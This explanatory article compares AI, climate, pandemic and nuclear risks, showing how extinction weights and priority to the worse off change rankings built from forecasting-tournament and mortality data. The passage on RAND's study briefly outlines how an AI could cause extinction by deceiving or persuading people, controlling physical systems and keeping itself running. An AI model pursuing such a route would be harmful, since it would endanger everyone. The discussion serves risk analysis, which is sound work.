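# How ethical weights change the ranking of AI, climate, pandemic and nuclear risks

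## What it means to rank catastrophic risks, and the choices involved

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or severely damage civilization worldwide. Researchers and policymakers often compare four such risks: artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Ranking them requires forecasts of how likely each event is, how many people it would kill and who they would be. It also requires ethical weights, which determine how much each loss counts.

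Suppose two people, Maya and Jonas, accept the same forecasts. Both believe AI is the most likely of the four risks to kill everyone, followed by nuclear war and then pandemics. They also believe climate change will kill a great many people over the century, most of them poor, but has almost no chance of causing human extinction. Maya ranks AI first, then nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. She thinks extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Jonas ranks the risks in the reverse order. He counts only the people who would die, and he gives more weight to a death among the very poor than to a death among the rich.

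Maya and Jonas agree on every forecast but disagree about what makes one loss worse than another, which is an ethical question. If Jonas adopted Maya's weights, he would get her list from his own figures. A better climate model might change both lists, and might even make them match by luck, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

### Which events count as catastrophes

Defining a catastrophe involves ethical choices, even before any weights are applied. One common definition is the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today means about 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute used this definition in a 2022 forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The institute asked about extinction separately, as its researcher Ezra Karger explains in the 80,000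 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects in a world where people survive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives three examples without extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.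 Greaves suggests 90% for "a large fraction" but finds 50% reasonable too.

Definitions vary considerably. Karger treats both extinction and the 10% event as types of existential catastrophe, while US federal law limits "existential risk" to human extinction. The same law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, and sets no death threshold. A review article, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term also lacks a single crisp definition in the research literature.

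The numerical thresholds that lawmakers and researchers set for catastrophe differ widely. *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, uses disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission's threshold for a major catastrophic threat is one billion DALYs by 2100. If a typical victim would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, that is equivalent to 25 million deaths, about a thirtieth of the 10% threshold, and the losses can build up over decades. The Commission's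 list therefore includes obesity and low educational attainment as well as nuclear war, although it puts threats that could end humanity in a separate tier.

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary events. It also includes a threshold of 25% of the population, which appears in a US government assessment of catastrophic risks.

| Definition | Terrorists kill 60 people with a chemical weapon that an AI model helped them design | Obesity costs billions of healthy years by 2100 | A natural pandemic kills 1 billion people in two years | A dictatorship takes permanent control of the world without bloodshed |
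|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of California: "catastrophic risk" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lancet Commission: one billion DALYs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% of humanity within five years | No | No | Yes | No |
| 25% of humanity | No | No | No | No |
| U.S. Code: "global catastrophic risk" | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Greaves: existential catastrophe | No | No | Only if civilization never recovers | Yes |

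Climate change moves on and off such lists in the same way. The Lancet Commission includes it among its major threats. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, describes how the US government assessment reached a different result. Its writers found no accepted definition of a catastrophic health risk from climate change, so they took the 25% threshold from an earlier report and concluded that deaths from climate change would not reach it even over a century. Both conclusions could be correct, because one billion DALYs is a far smaller loss than the deaths of 25% of humanity, or 2 billion people.

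A threshold is a crude set of weights. Ranking risks by their chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, for example, implies weights that few people would defend if they saw them written down: an event that kills 700 million people gets no weight, and one that kills 900 million gets the same weight as extinction.

### A formula for the score

A score that adds up losses over all outcomes, large and small, needs no threshold. For each outcome that a risk could lead to, one multiplies the deaths in each group of people by that group's weight, adds the groups together, and multiplies the result by the outcome's probability. The sum over all outcomes, plus the probability of extinction times an extra weight K, is the risk's score:

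Score = Σ p(o) × [ Σ d(o, g) × w(g) ] + p(extinction) × K

The outer sum is over the outcomes o, which must not overlap, and the inner sum is over the groups g. p(o) is the probability of an outcome, d(o, g) is the number of deaths it would cause in a group, and w(g) is the weight on a death in that group. K is how much extinction counts beyond the deaths it causes, measured in additional deaths.

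Two invented risks, each with only one bad outcome, show what the symbols do. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Risk | p | d, poorer people | d, richer people | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 50% | 30 million | 10 million | No |
| Virus | 0.1% | 7 billion | 1 billion | Yes |

With every w at 1 and K at zero, the score is the number of expected deaths. The famine scores 20 million (half of 40 million) and the virus 8 million (a thousandth of 8 billion), so the famine is worse.

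Four choices turn this bare count into something that Maya or Jonas would accept:

- The count settles what d measures, which could be deaths, years of life lost, or deaths with a surcharge when many people die together.
- The extinction weight is the size of K.
- Priority to the worse off means a higher w for groups whose members have worse lives.
- Regional exposure is the way a risk's deaths divide among the groups g.

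Changing K is enough to reverse the order. When K is zero, the virus scores 12 million points less than the famine. K is multiplied by one thousandth in the virus's score, so the two risks score the same when K is 12 billion. This is the break-even weight, the value at which two risks change places. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than its 8 billion deaths by more than another 12 billion deaths must rank the virus as the worse risk. People can use this result without knowing their exact K, as long as they can judge whether it is above or below 12 billion.

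The weights also interact. If a death among poorer people counts double, the famine's score rises to 35 million and the virus's to 15 million, and the break-even value of K rises from 12 billion to 20 billion. Someone who gives priority to the worse off must therefore give extinction more weight for the virus to rank above the famine.

Regional exposure differs from the other three choices because where people would die is a question of fact, and the ethical choice is whether it should matter. Where the deaths occur affects the score only if the weights w differ, in which case it can decide the ranking. With poorer people still given double weight and K set at 15 billion, the famine scores 35 million and the virus 30 million. If the famine would instead kill 10 million poorer people and 30 million richer ones, the reverse of the table, its score would fall to 25 million and the virus would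 rank as worse, although neither death toll would have changed.

The case for unequal weights comes from prioritarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines this as the view that gains and losses matter more, morally, when they affect people at lower levels of well-being. Utilitarians add up well-being without regard to who has it. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a parent of two children can move to a suburb, which would be better for the healthy child, or to a city, where the other child could get treatment for a serious condition. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the ill child would from the city, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. A prioritarian can choose the city because the ill child is worse off to begin with. The stronger the priority given to the worse off, the larger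 the healthy child's gain would have to be to change that decision. The entry measures well-being over a whole lifetime, so the income-based weight in the famine example is only a stand-in for what prioritarians care about.

K is the most disputed of the settings. Greaves points out that if one judges the world by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, it follows naturally that early extinction is an enormous loss, which makes K very large. This is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge outcomes by their effects on particular people. Those who put relieving suffering far above creating happiness may not think extinction is bad at all. K is even negative for some writers, who hold that extinction would be a net good because of the harm humans do to animals.

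The formula counts only deaths and extinction, a gap that is especially relevant to AI. A permanent world dictatorship that killed no one would score zero, although Greaves and many others who write about existential risk would place it among the worst things that could happen. Anyone who agrees has to add a term for it, with its own probability and weight.

### Most probable, worst in expectation, and most worth the next dollar

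"Which risk is the greatest?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer one while they argue about another.

The simplest way to rank catastrophic risks is by how likely they are to happen. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. This kind of ranking involves no ethical weights except those implicit in the thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe or extinction.

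The formula ranks risks by how bad they are in expectation, so the most probable risk is not always the worst. The invented famine is 500 times as probable as the virus, but the virus is worse for anyone whose K is high enough. A low probability can also outweigh an extreme death toll. According to Anderson, the Lancet Commission accepted that asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes could in theory end humanity, but left them off its list because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

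A ranking of risks by how bad they are can also differ from a ranking by where extra effort does the most good. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, multiplies three factors to estimate the good done per extra person or dollar. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how many resources already go towards it. The score in the formula affects only scale. Suppose a billion dollars would cut the famine's probability by a hundredth of its present value and the virus's by a tenth. Even with equal weights and K at zero, the money would do four times as much good against the virus, though the famine is the worse risk. Maya could likewise rank AI as the worst of the four risks and still give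 her next dollar to pandemic preparedness, if she thought it would achieve more there.

Whether a society should spend money to avert one catastrophe can depend on what it does about others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

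The Lancet Commission's figures show how easily these questions get mixed. The Commission compares threats by "amenable" DALYs, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. Anderson reports 23 billion amenable DALYs for obesity. A disaster that killed as many people in the best scenario as in the worst would score zero, however terrible it was. The measure therefore combines how bad a threat is with how much policy could change it. It leaves out what the change would cost, so a government cannot use it alone to decide where to spend its next dollar.

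## Where the probabilities and death tolls come from

A score requires a probability and a death toll for every outcome. Historical records provide neither for most catastrophic risks, because no war, disease or machine has killed 10% of humanity within five years in modern times. The figures in public debate are mostly judgments that researchers collect from specialists or from people with good forecasting records. Climate change is the exception, because its death projections come from models of how temperature affects mortality.

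In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about several risks, using the same definitions, so the figures are unusually easy to compare. Together with a climate projection and two assumed death tolls, they are enough for a worked example. But they record what informed people believed four years ago. The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

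### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) began in June 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters earned the label by predicting things like election results and gold prices a year or two ahead. The institute found the experts through advertising and through organizations, university departments and laboratories that work on the risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* acknowledges that this did not produce a representative sample of any field. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common.

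In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated its own again. Participants wrote over five million words explaining their reasons during the process.

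Forecasts for 2100 are hard to reward because nobody can check them in time to pay the forecasters. For dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people who scored well on these predictions gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. For AI experts the figures were 0.24% and 3%.

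This is only weak evidence for the lower numbers. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, and they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The top fifth of AI experts was five people.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, a bias that is harder to expose when the outcome won't be known for decades.

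In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people from the two ends of the AI debate. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the question, but the groups barely converged. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would either cause extinction or at least halve the population and greatly reduce well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The main tournament figures also stop at 2100, which makes the risk from AI look more disputed than it would over a longer horizon.

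### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts for extinction and for a catastrophe that passes the 10% threshold.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
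| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. AI experts gave higher probabilities of both outcomes from AI than nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons.

The expert columns are hard to compare across rows because each of the first four rows comes only from specialists in that risk. In the last column, engineered pathogens look more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity, but when the institute pooled experts from all fields, they ranked biological risks last. The difference comes from comparing biologists' estimates of biological risk with nuclear specialists' estimates of nuclear risk. The samples are also small, with about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and, for the pathogen figures,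 seven biological risk experts.

Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to kill everyone.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction, but they disagree about whether one will happen at all. With engineered pathogens, they disagree more about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction. The experts thought a catastrophe about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction a hundred times as likely.

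For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that a global war would. Those with low extinction forecasts pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live on remote islands and in the Arctic.

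Forecasters also disagreed on a starting point for the chance of nuclear war. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, while others started from zero because neither bombing came close to killing 10% of humanity. One team noted that this choice could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

People arguing over AI had even less history to draw on. In Hadshar's list of the main arguments, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Those who were worried answered that an AI could use many means, including biological and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

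All the extinction figures share a measurement problem. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public alongside the tournament. Readers of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the survey asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already formed a view. That is plausible, but the effect on participants could still be large. A superforecaster who entered 0.01% for engineered pathogens may not have had a firm reason to prefer it to 0.001%.

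Using medians instead of averages also tends to lower the probabilities, and any expected death tolls based on them, because a few people who think extinction quite likely hardly affect a median, however high their forecasts are.

### Why pathogens were separate and climate change was missing

The institute kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because participants had to argue in writing, and a persuasive argument that a disease could kill a billion people might also help someone make it. Instead, it put these questions in surveys before and after the tournament and asked for numbers without reasons. The pathogen figures therefore did not go through the staged debate that produced the AI and nuclear figures. A biology expert who took part later wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that this policy was part of the reason superforecasters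 were not convinced of the danger.

The main tournament did include a lower threshold, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this by 2100 at 4% for engineered pathogens and 3.63% for natural ones. Biological risk experts put it at 10.25% and 8.14%. For natural pathogens, many teams started from the 20% to 24% chance they estimated from history, then lowered it to account for modern medicine. The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens falls from 4% to 0.8% when the threshold rises from 1% of humanity to 10%.

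Climate change has no comparable figure. According to a passage of the tournament report that another Astral Codex Ten reader quoted, climate experts told the institute that climate change would act too slowly to kill 10% of humanity within five years. In pilot interviews, they also gave extinction from climate change an extremely low probability. The first reason depends on the definition of a catastrophe and is little guide to the number of deaths. If climate change killed a billion people evenly over a century, it would never meet the threshold.

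Some researchers think experts have paid too little attention to the worst climate scenarios. In *Climate Endgame*, a paper covered by Fortune (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that rapid warming could destabilize fragile states and amplify wars, famines and infectious disease. They asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for a special report on catastrophic outcomes. They describe how warming could lead to catastrophe but do not give a probability of extinction.

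### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

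By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The resolved questions do not show that the experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all of these questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. More importantly, forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-term risks.

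The misses on AI do count against the 2022 reasoning about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, existed by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because only some participants answered.) Anyone who now considers AGI by 2070 close to certain can use these higher figures to adjust for timing, while leaving open how dangerous such systems would be.

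### Estimates from individuals and smaller groups

The best-known estimates before the tournament came from the philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly a century at 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. His definition is broader than extinction, so his probabilities are hard to compare with the tournament's, but the rankings can still be compared. Ord thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

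In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported the figure in its newsletter, *AISN #81*. The estimate is about nine times the 1.1% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction from AI by 2050, and it covers a much shorter period. Hubinger works closely with the technology and has seen four years of progress that the tournament's participants had not. But opinions vary widely. Hubinger's colleagues or critics might give 1% or 50%, and readers can't tell from one person's estimate whom to believe.

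A larger recent survey asked about less extreme events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts saw a 20% chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%. Opinion may well have shifted, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures, because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was far higher. A death toll of 5 million would be 1/160 of that threshold.

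Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, used an even lower threshold. Seven of its members estimated the chance that each of a long list of causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years.

| Cause | Chance of over 1 million deaths in one year, within ten years | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
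| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

Natural pandemics are more than twice as likely as AI to pass this threshold. But the superforecasters rate AI as twice as likely as natural pathogens to kill 10% of humanity by 2100. The two sets of estimates cover different periods and come from different forecasters, but the difference in threshold probably explains much of the reversal. Pandemics that kill a million people in a year are fairly common. Samotsvety counts four in the last century, which implies a chance of about 34% per decade before any adjustment. Pandemics that kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, are much rarer.

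A group's figure for AI can depend heavily on one belief about technology. One forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, the forecaster put the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70%, including deaths in wars fought with AI. If it did not, the chance was 20%. Together these give an overall chance of 40%. Another member of the same group said 1%.

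Samotsvety also counts an event under every heading that fits, so an AI-designed disease released in a world war would appear in three rows. Adding up the rows would therefore count some deaths more than once. Because the risks themselves overlap, a ranking of AI against pandemics depends partly on how such events are classified.

### RAND's two assessments

A US law required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risk, and they asked a research center run by RAND, a research organization, to do the analysis. RAND (2024) reviewed what is known about AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, without holding a forecasting contest. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next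 decade. As Pielke describes, this assessment used the 25% threshold for climate deaths.

A review of this kind explains well how each hazard could cause harm and how solid the evidence is. It is less useful for scoring the hazards, because the type of evidence varies so much between them. For example, geologists can use traces of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

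RAND researchers later examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. For each route, they asked what it would physically take to kill everyone. One of the researchers explains their reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

Existing nuclear arsenals looked insufficient to cause extinction, because humans are too numerous and widely spread. Killing everyone with a pathogen would be similarly difficult. One that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. The climate route was harder to dismiss, since industry could in principle produce enough of certain extremely potent greenhouse gases to make the planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but they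 could not rule it out. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, deceive or persuade people into helping, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

The study gives no probability, but it helps in judging the tournament's ratios. Seven biological risk experts implied that a third of the catastrophes from engineered pathogens would end in extinction. That seems high given RAND's arithmetic, since almost every such disease would have to be close to perfectly lethal and also reach nearly every isolated community. The superforecasters' 1% is more consistent with RAND's analysis. It is less clear how the study applies to AI, because a persistent AI could hunt for survivors or combine several methods, which a virus cannot do.

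### Projections of deaths from climate change

Climate researchers estimate deaths differently. They measure how death rates have changed with temperature in the past and apply that relationship to a projected future climate. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler used this approach to project that if emissions stay high and the world warms by about 4°C, 83 million more people would die by 2100 than without climate change.

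Lower emissions would reduce the total sharply. Bressler also counts only deaths from temperature itself, leaving out floods, crop failures, infectious disease and wars, all of which could add to the total. One Samotsvety forecaster cites a World Health Organization figure of 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050, which would come to about 20 million if it held for 80 years. The two totals differ by a factor of four, and both are far below the 800 million deaths that count as a catastrophe.

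Bressler's projection averages about a million deaths a year over eight decades, most of them late in the century. Samotsvety's forecasters gave climate change a 2.5% chance of directly killing a million people in any one of the next ten years. These estimates are compatible because a toll that builds slowly can be very large by 2100 without any catastrophic year in the near future.

### The inputs for the worked example

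The example uses the tournament's figures for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and Bressler's projection for climate change. It illustrates how ethical weights affect a ranking, but the inputs are too old and uncertain to settle which risk is worst.

The tournament's catastrophe figures include extinction, because an event that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people. The outcomes in the formula must not overlap, so we subtract the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure. For AI, superforecasters gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, which leaves 1.75% for a catastrophe with survivors. Subtracting medians is not strictly correct, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

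| Risk | Catastrophe with survivors, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe with survivors, experts | Extinction, experts | Deaths if there are survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.75% | 0.38% | 9% | 3% | 2 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | 3.926% | 0.074% | 7.45% | 0.55% | 2 billion |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.79% | 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 2 billion |
| Climate change | Treated as certain | 0% | Treated as certain | 0% | 83 million |

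Extinction means 8 billion deaths in every row. The toll of 2 billion for a catastrophe with survivors is an assumption, because the tournament asked only whether deaths would pass 10% of humanity. The true figure could be anywhere from 800 million to nearly everyone, and it probably differs between risks. A nuclear war might kill far more than 2 billion people if a severe nuclear winter followed, but otherwise might not reach the 10% threshold. Halving the assumed toll for one risk would halve its expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors.

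The example leaves out natural pandemics. Including them would raise the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a pathogen catastrophe from 0.8% to 1.8% but barely change their estimate of the chance of extinction. The example also leaves out smaller disasters. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would add nothing to the nuclear row, whereas the climate row counts every projected death. This makes climate change look relatively worse in a comparison of total deaths.

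The zero for extinction from climate change has the opposite effect. Climate experts described the chance as extremely low, not zero. The difference hardly matters in a simple count of deaths, since even a 0.001% chance of extinction would add only 80,000 expected deaths to the 83 million. It matters much more when extinction has a large weight of its own, because a probability of zero cancels that weight, however large it is.

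## Ranking by total deaths

The simplest score gives every death the same weight and extinction no extra weight, so a risk's score is its expected number of deaths by 2100. For AI, the superforecasters gave a 1.75% chance of a catastrophe with survivors. Multiplying this by the assumed toll of 2 billion gives 35 million expected deaths. Their 0.38% chance of extinction, multiplied by 8 billion, adds another 30 million, for a total of 65 million. The other totals are calculated the same way (all figures are in millions).

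| Risk | Catastrophes with survivors, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Total, superforecasters | Total, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 78.5 | 5.9 | 84 | 193 |
| Climate change | 83 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| AI | 35 | 30.4 | 65 | 420 |
| Engineered pathogens | 15.8 | 0.8 | 17 | 120 |

The superforecasters' odds put nuclear weapons first, which matches neither Maya's ranking nor Jonas's. The experts' odds give Maya's ranking, with AI first and climate change last, even with K at zero. So someone can agree with Maya's ranking because of their forecasts, without sharing her view of extinction.

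The superforecasters' order depends heavily on the assumed toll of 2 billion deaths for a catastrophe with survivors (D). Extinction accounts for nearly half of AI's total but only 7% of the nuclear total, so lowering D reduces the nuclear score more. AI scores 0.0175 × D + 30.4 million, and nuclear weapons score 0.03926 × D + 5.9 million. The two are equal when D is about 1.1 billion, and AI scores higher below that. Such a toll is quite possible, since the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is 800 million deaths. If AI's toll stayed at 2 billion, AI would score higher once the nuclear toll fell below 1.5 billion.

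Nuclear weapons and climate change are practically tied. A 2% cut in D would reverse their order, and the climate figure is uncertain by much more than 2%. Bressler's central estimate is 83 million deaths if emissions stay high, but 9 million if warming stops at 2.4°C. If these were the only two possibilities, climate change would rank above AI only if the high-emissions scenario had a probability above 76%. At even odds, the expected toll from climate change would be 46 million.

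### Pandemics below the threshold

The 10% threshold excludes nearly all the pandemics that people have reason to expect. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a Center for Global Development paper, puts the average toll of respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year. The later book chapter based on the paper gives the same figure. At that rate, respiratory pandemics would kill 185 million people over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, more than twice the nuclear total.

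The historical record contains too few severe pandemics for a simple average, so the team simulated 100,000 possible versions of the next year. The simulations covered outbreaks of influenza and new coronaviruses, varying how easily each virus spreads, how deadly it is and how governments respond. Most simulated years have few or no deaths, but a few have enormous numbers. Outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the simulated events but 68% of the deaths.

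Even so, the simulated death toll reaches 220 million, or less than 3% of humanity, only once in 1,000 years. A pandemic that killed at least 100 million people would be among the worst disasters in history, and its probability in the simulation is 0.6% a year. If the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one by 2100 is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^74, or 36%. Yet a pandemic that killed 100 million people would be left out of a count that includes only events with at least 800 million deaths.

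Madhav and colleagues regard 2.5 million as a lower bound. It leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, unknown types of pathogen and deaths from overloaded hospitals. They also expect the risk to rise as people travel more and have more contact with wild animals.

However, the tournament's forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the simulation, which implies a chance of about 45% that a natural pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biological risk experts. The historical rate that many teams started from was also lower, at about half the simulation's rate.

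The disagreement is large enough to change the ranking. In the simulation, pandemics that kill fewer than 50 million people cause about 800,000 deaths in an average year, or 59 million by 2100. If larger pandemics were only as frequent as the superforecasters' 3.63% implies, they would add roughly 7 million deaths, bringing the total to 66 million, about the same as for AI.

Natural pandemics rank first if they kill more than 1.14 million people in an average year. The simulation's figure could therefore be double the true value without changing their rank. But 185 million deaths looks closer to the top of a reasonable range than to the bottom. If engineered pathogens count as the same risk, the total for all pandemics is between 83 million and 202 million.

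Smaller events would also add to the other rows. The nuclear total would reach 185 million if wars below the threshold added another 101 million expected deaths, which is about what a 50% chance of a war that kills 200 million people would add.

### Years of life and DALYs

Counting deaths gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. Counting life-years instead measures how much longer each person would have lived. Madhav and colleagues break down their figure of 2.5 million deaths by age, which allows a rough conversion to life-years. For most age groups, the table subtracts the middle of the age band from a life expectancy of 73. This would leave almost no remaining years for the two oldest groups, but people who reach 70 usually live well beyond 73, so the table uses 12 and 5 years for them.

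| Age | Deaths in an average year | Years lost per death | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 66,000 | 73 | 4.8 million |
| 1–9 | 200,000 | 68 | 13.6 million |
| 10–19 | 110,000 | 58 | 6.4 million |
| 20–39 | 710,000 | 43 | 30.5 million |
| 40–59 | 530,000 | 23 | 12.2 million |
| 60–79 | 620,000 | 12 | 7.4 million |
| 80 and over | 220,000 | 5 | 1.1 million |
| All ages | 2.5 million | 31 on average | 76 million |

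People over 60 account for a third of the deaths but only about a ninth of the lost years.

DALYs add illness to this total. A survivor who spends ten years with lung damage that takes away a fifth of good health adds two DALYs. Twelve such survivors together lose slightly more than one person who dies at 50. The pandemic estimate omits illness and lasting after-effects, so the true number would be higher than 76 million DALYs a year.

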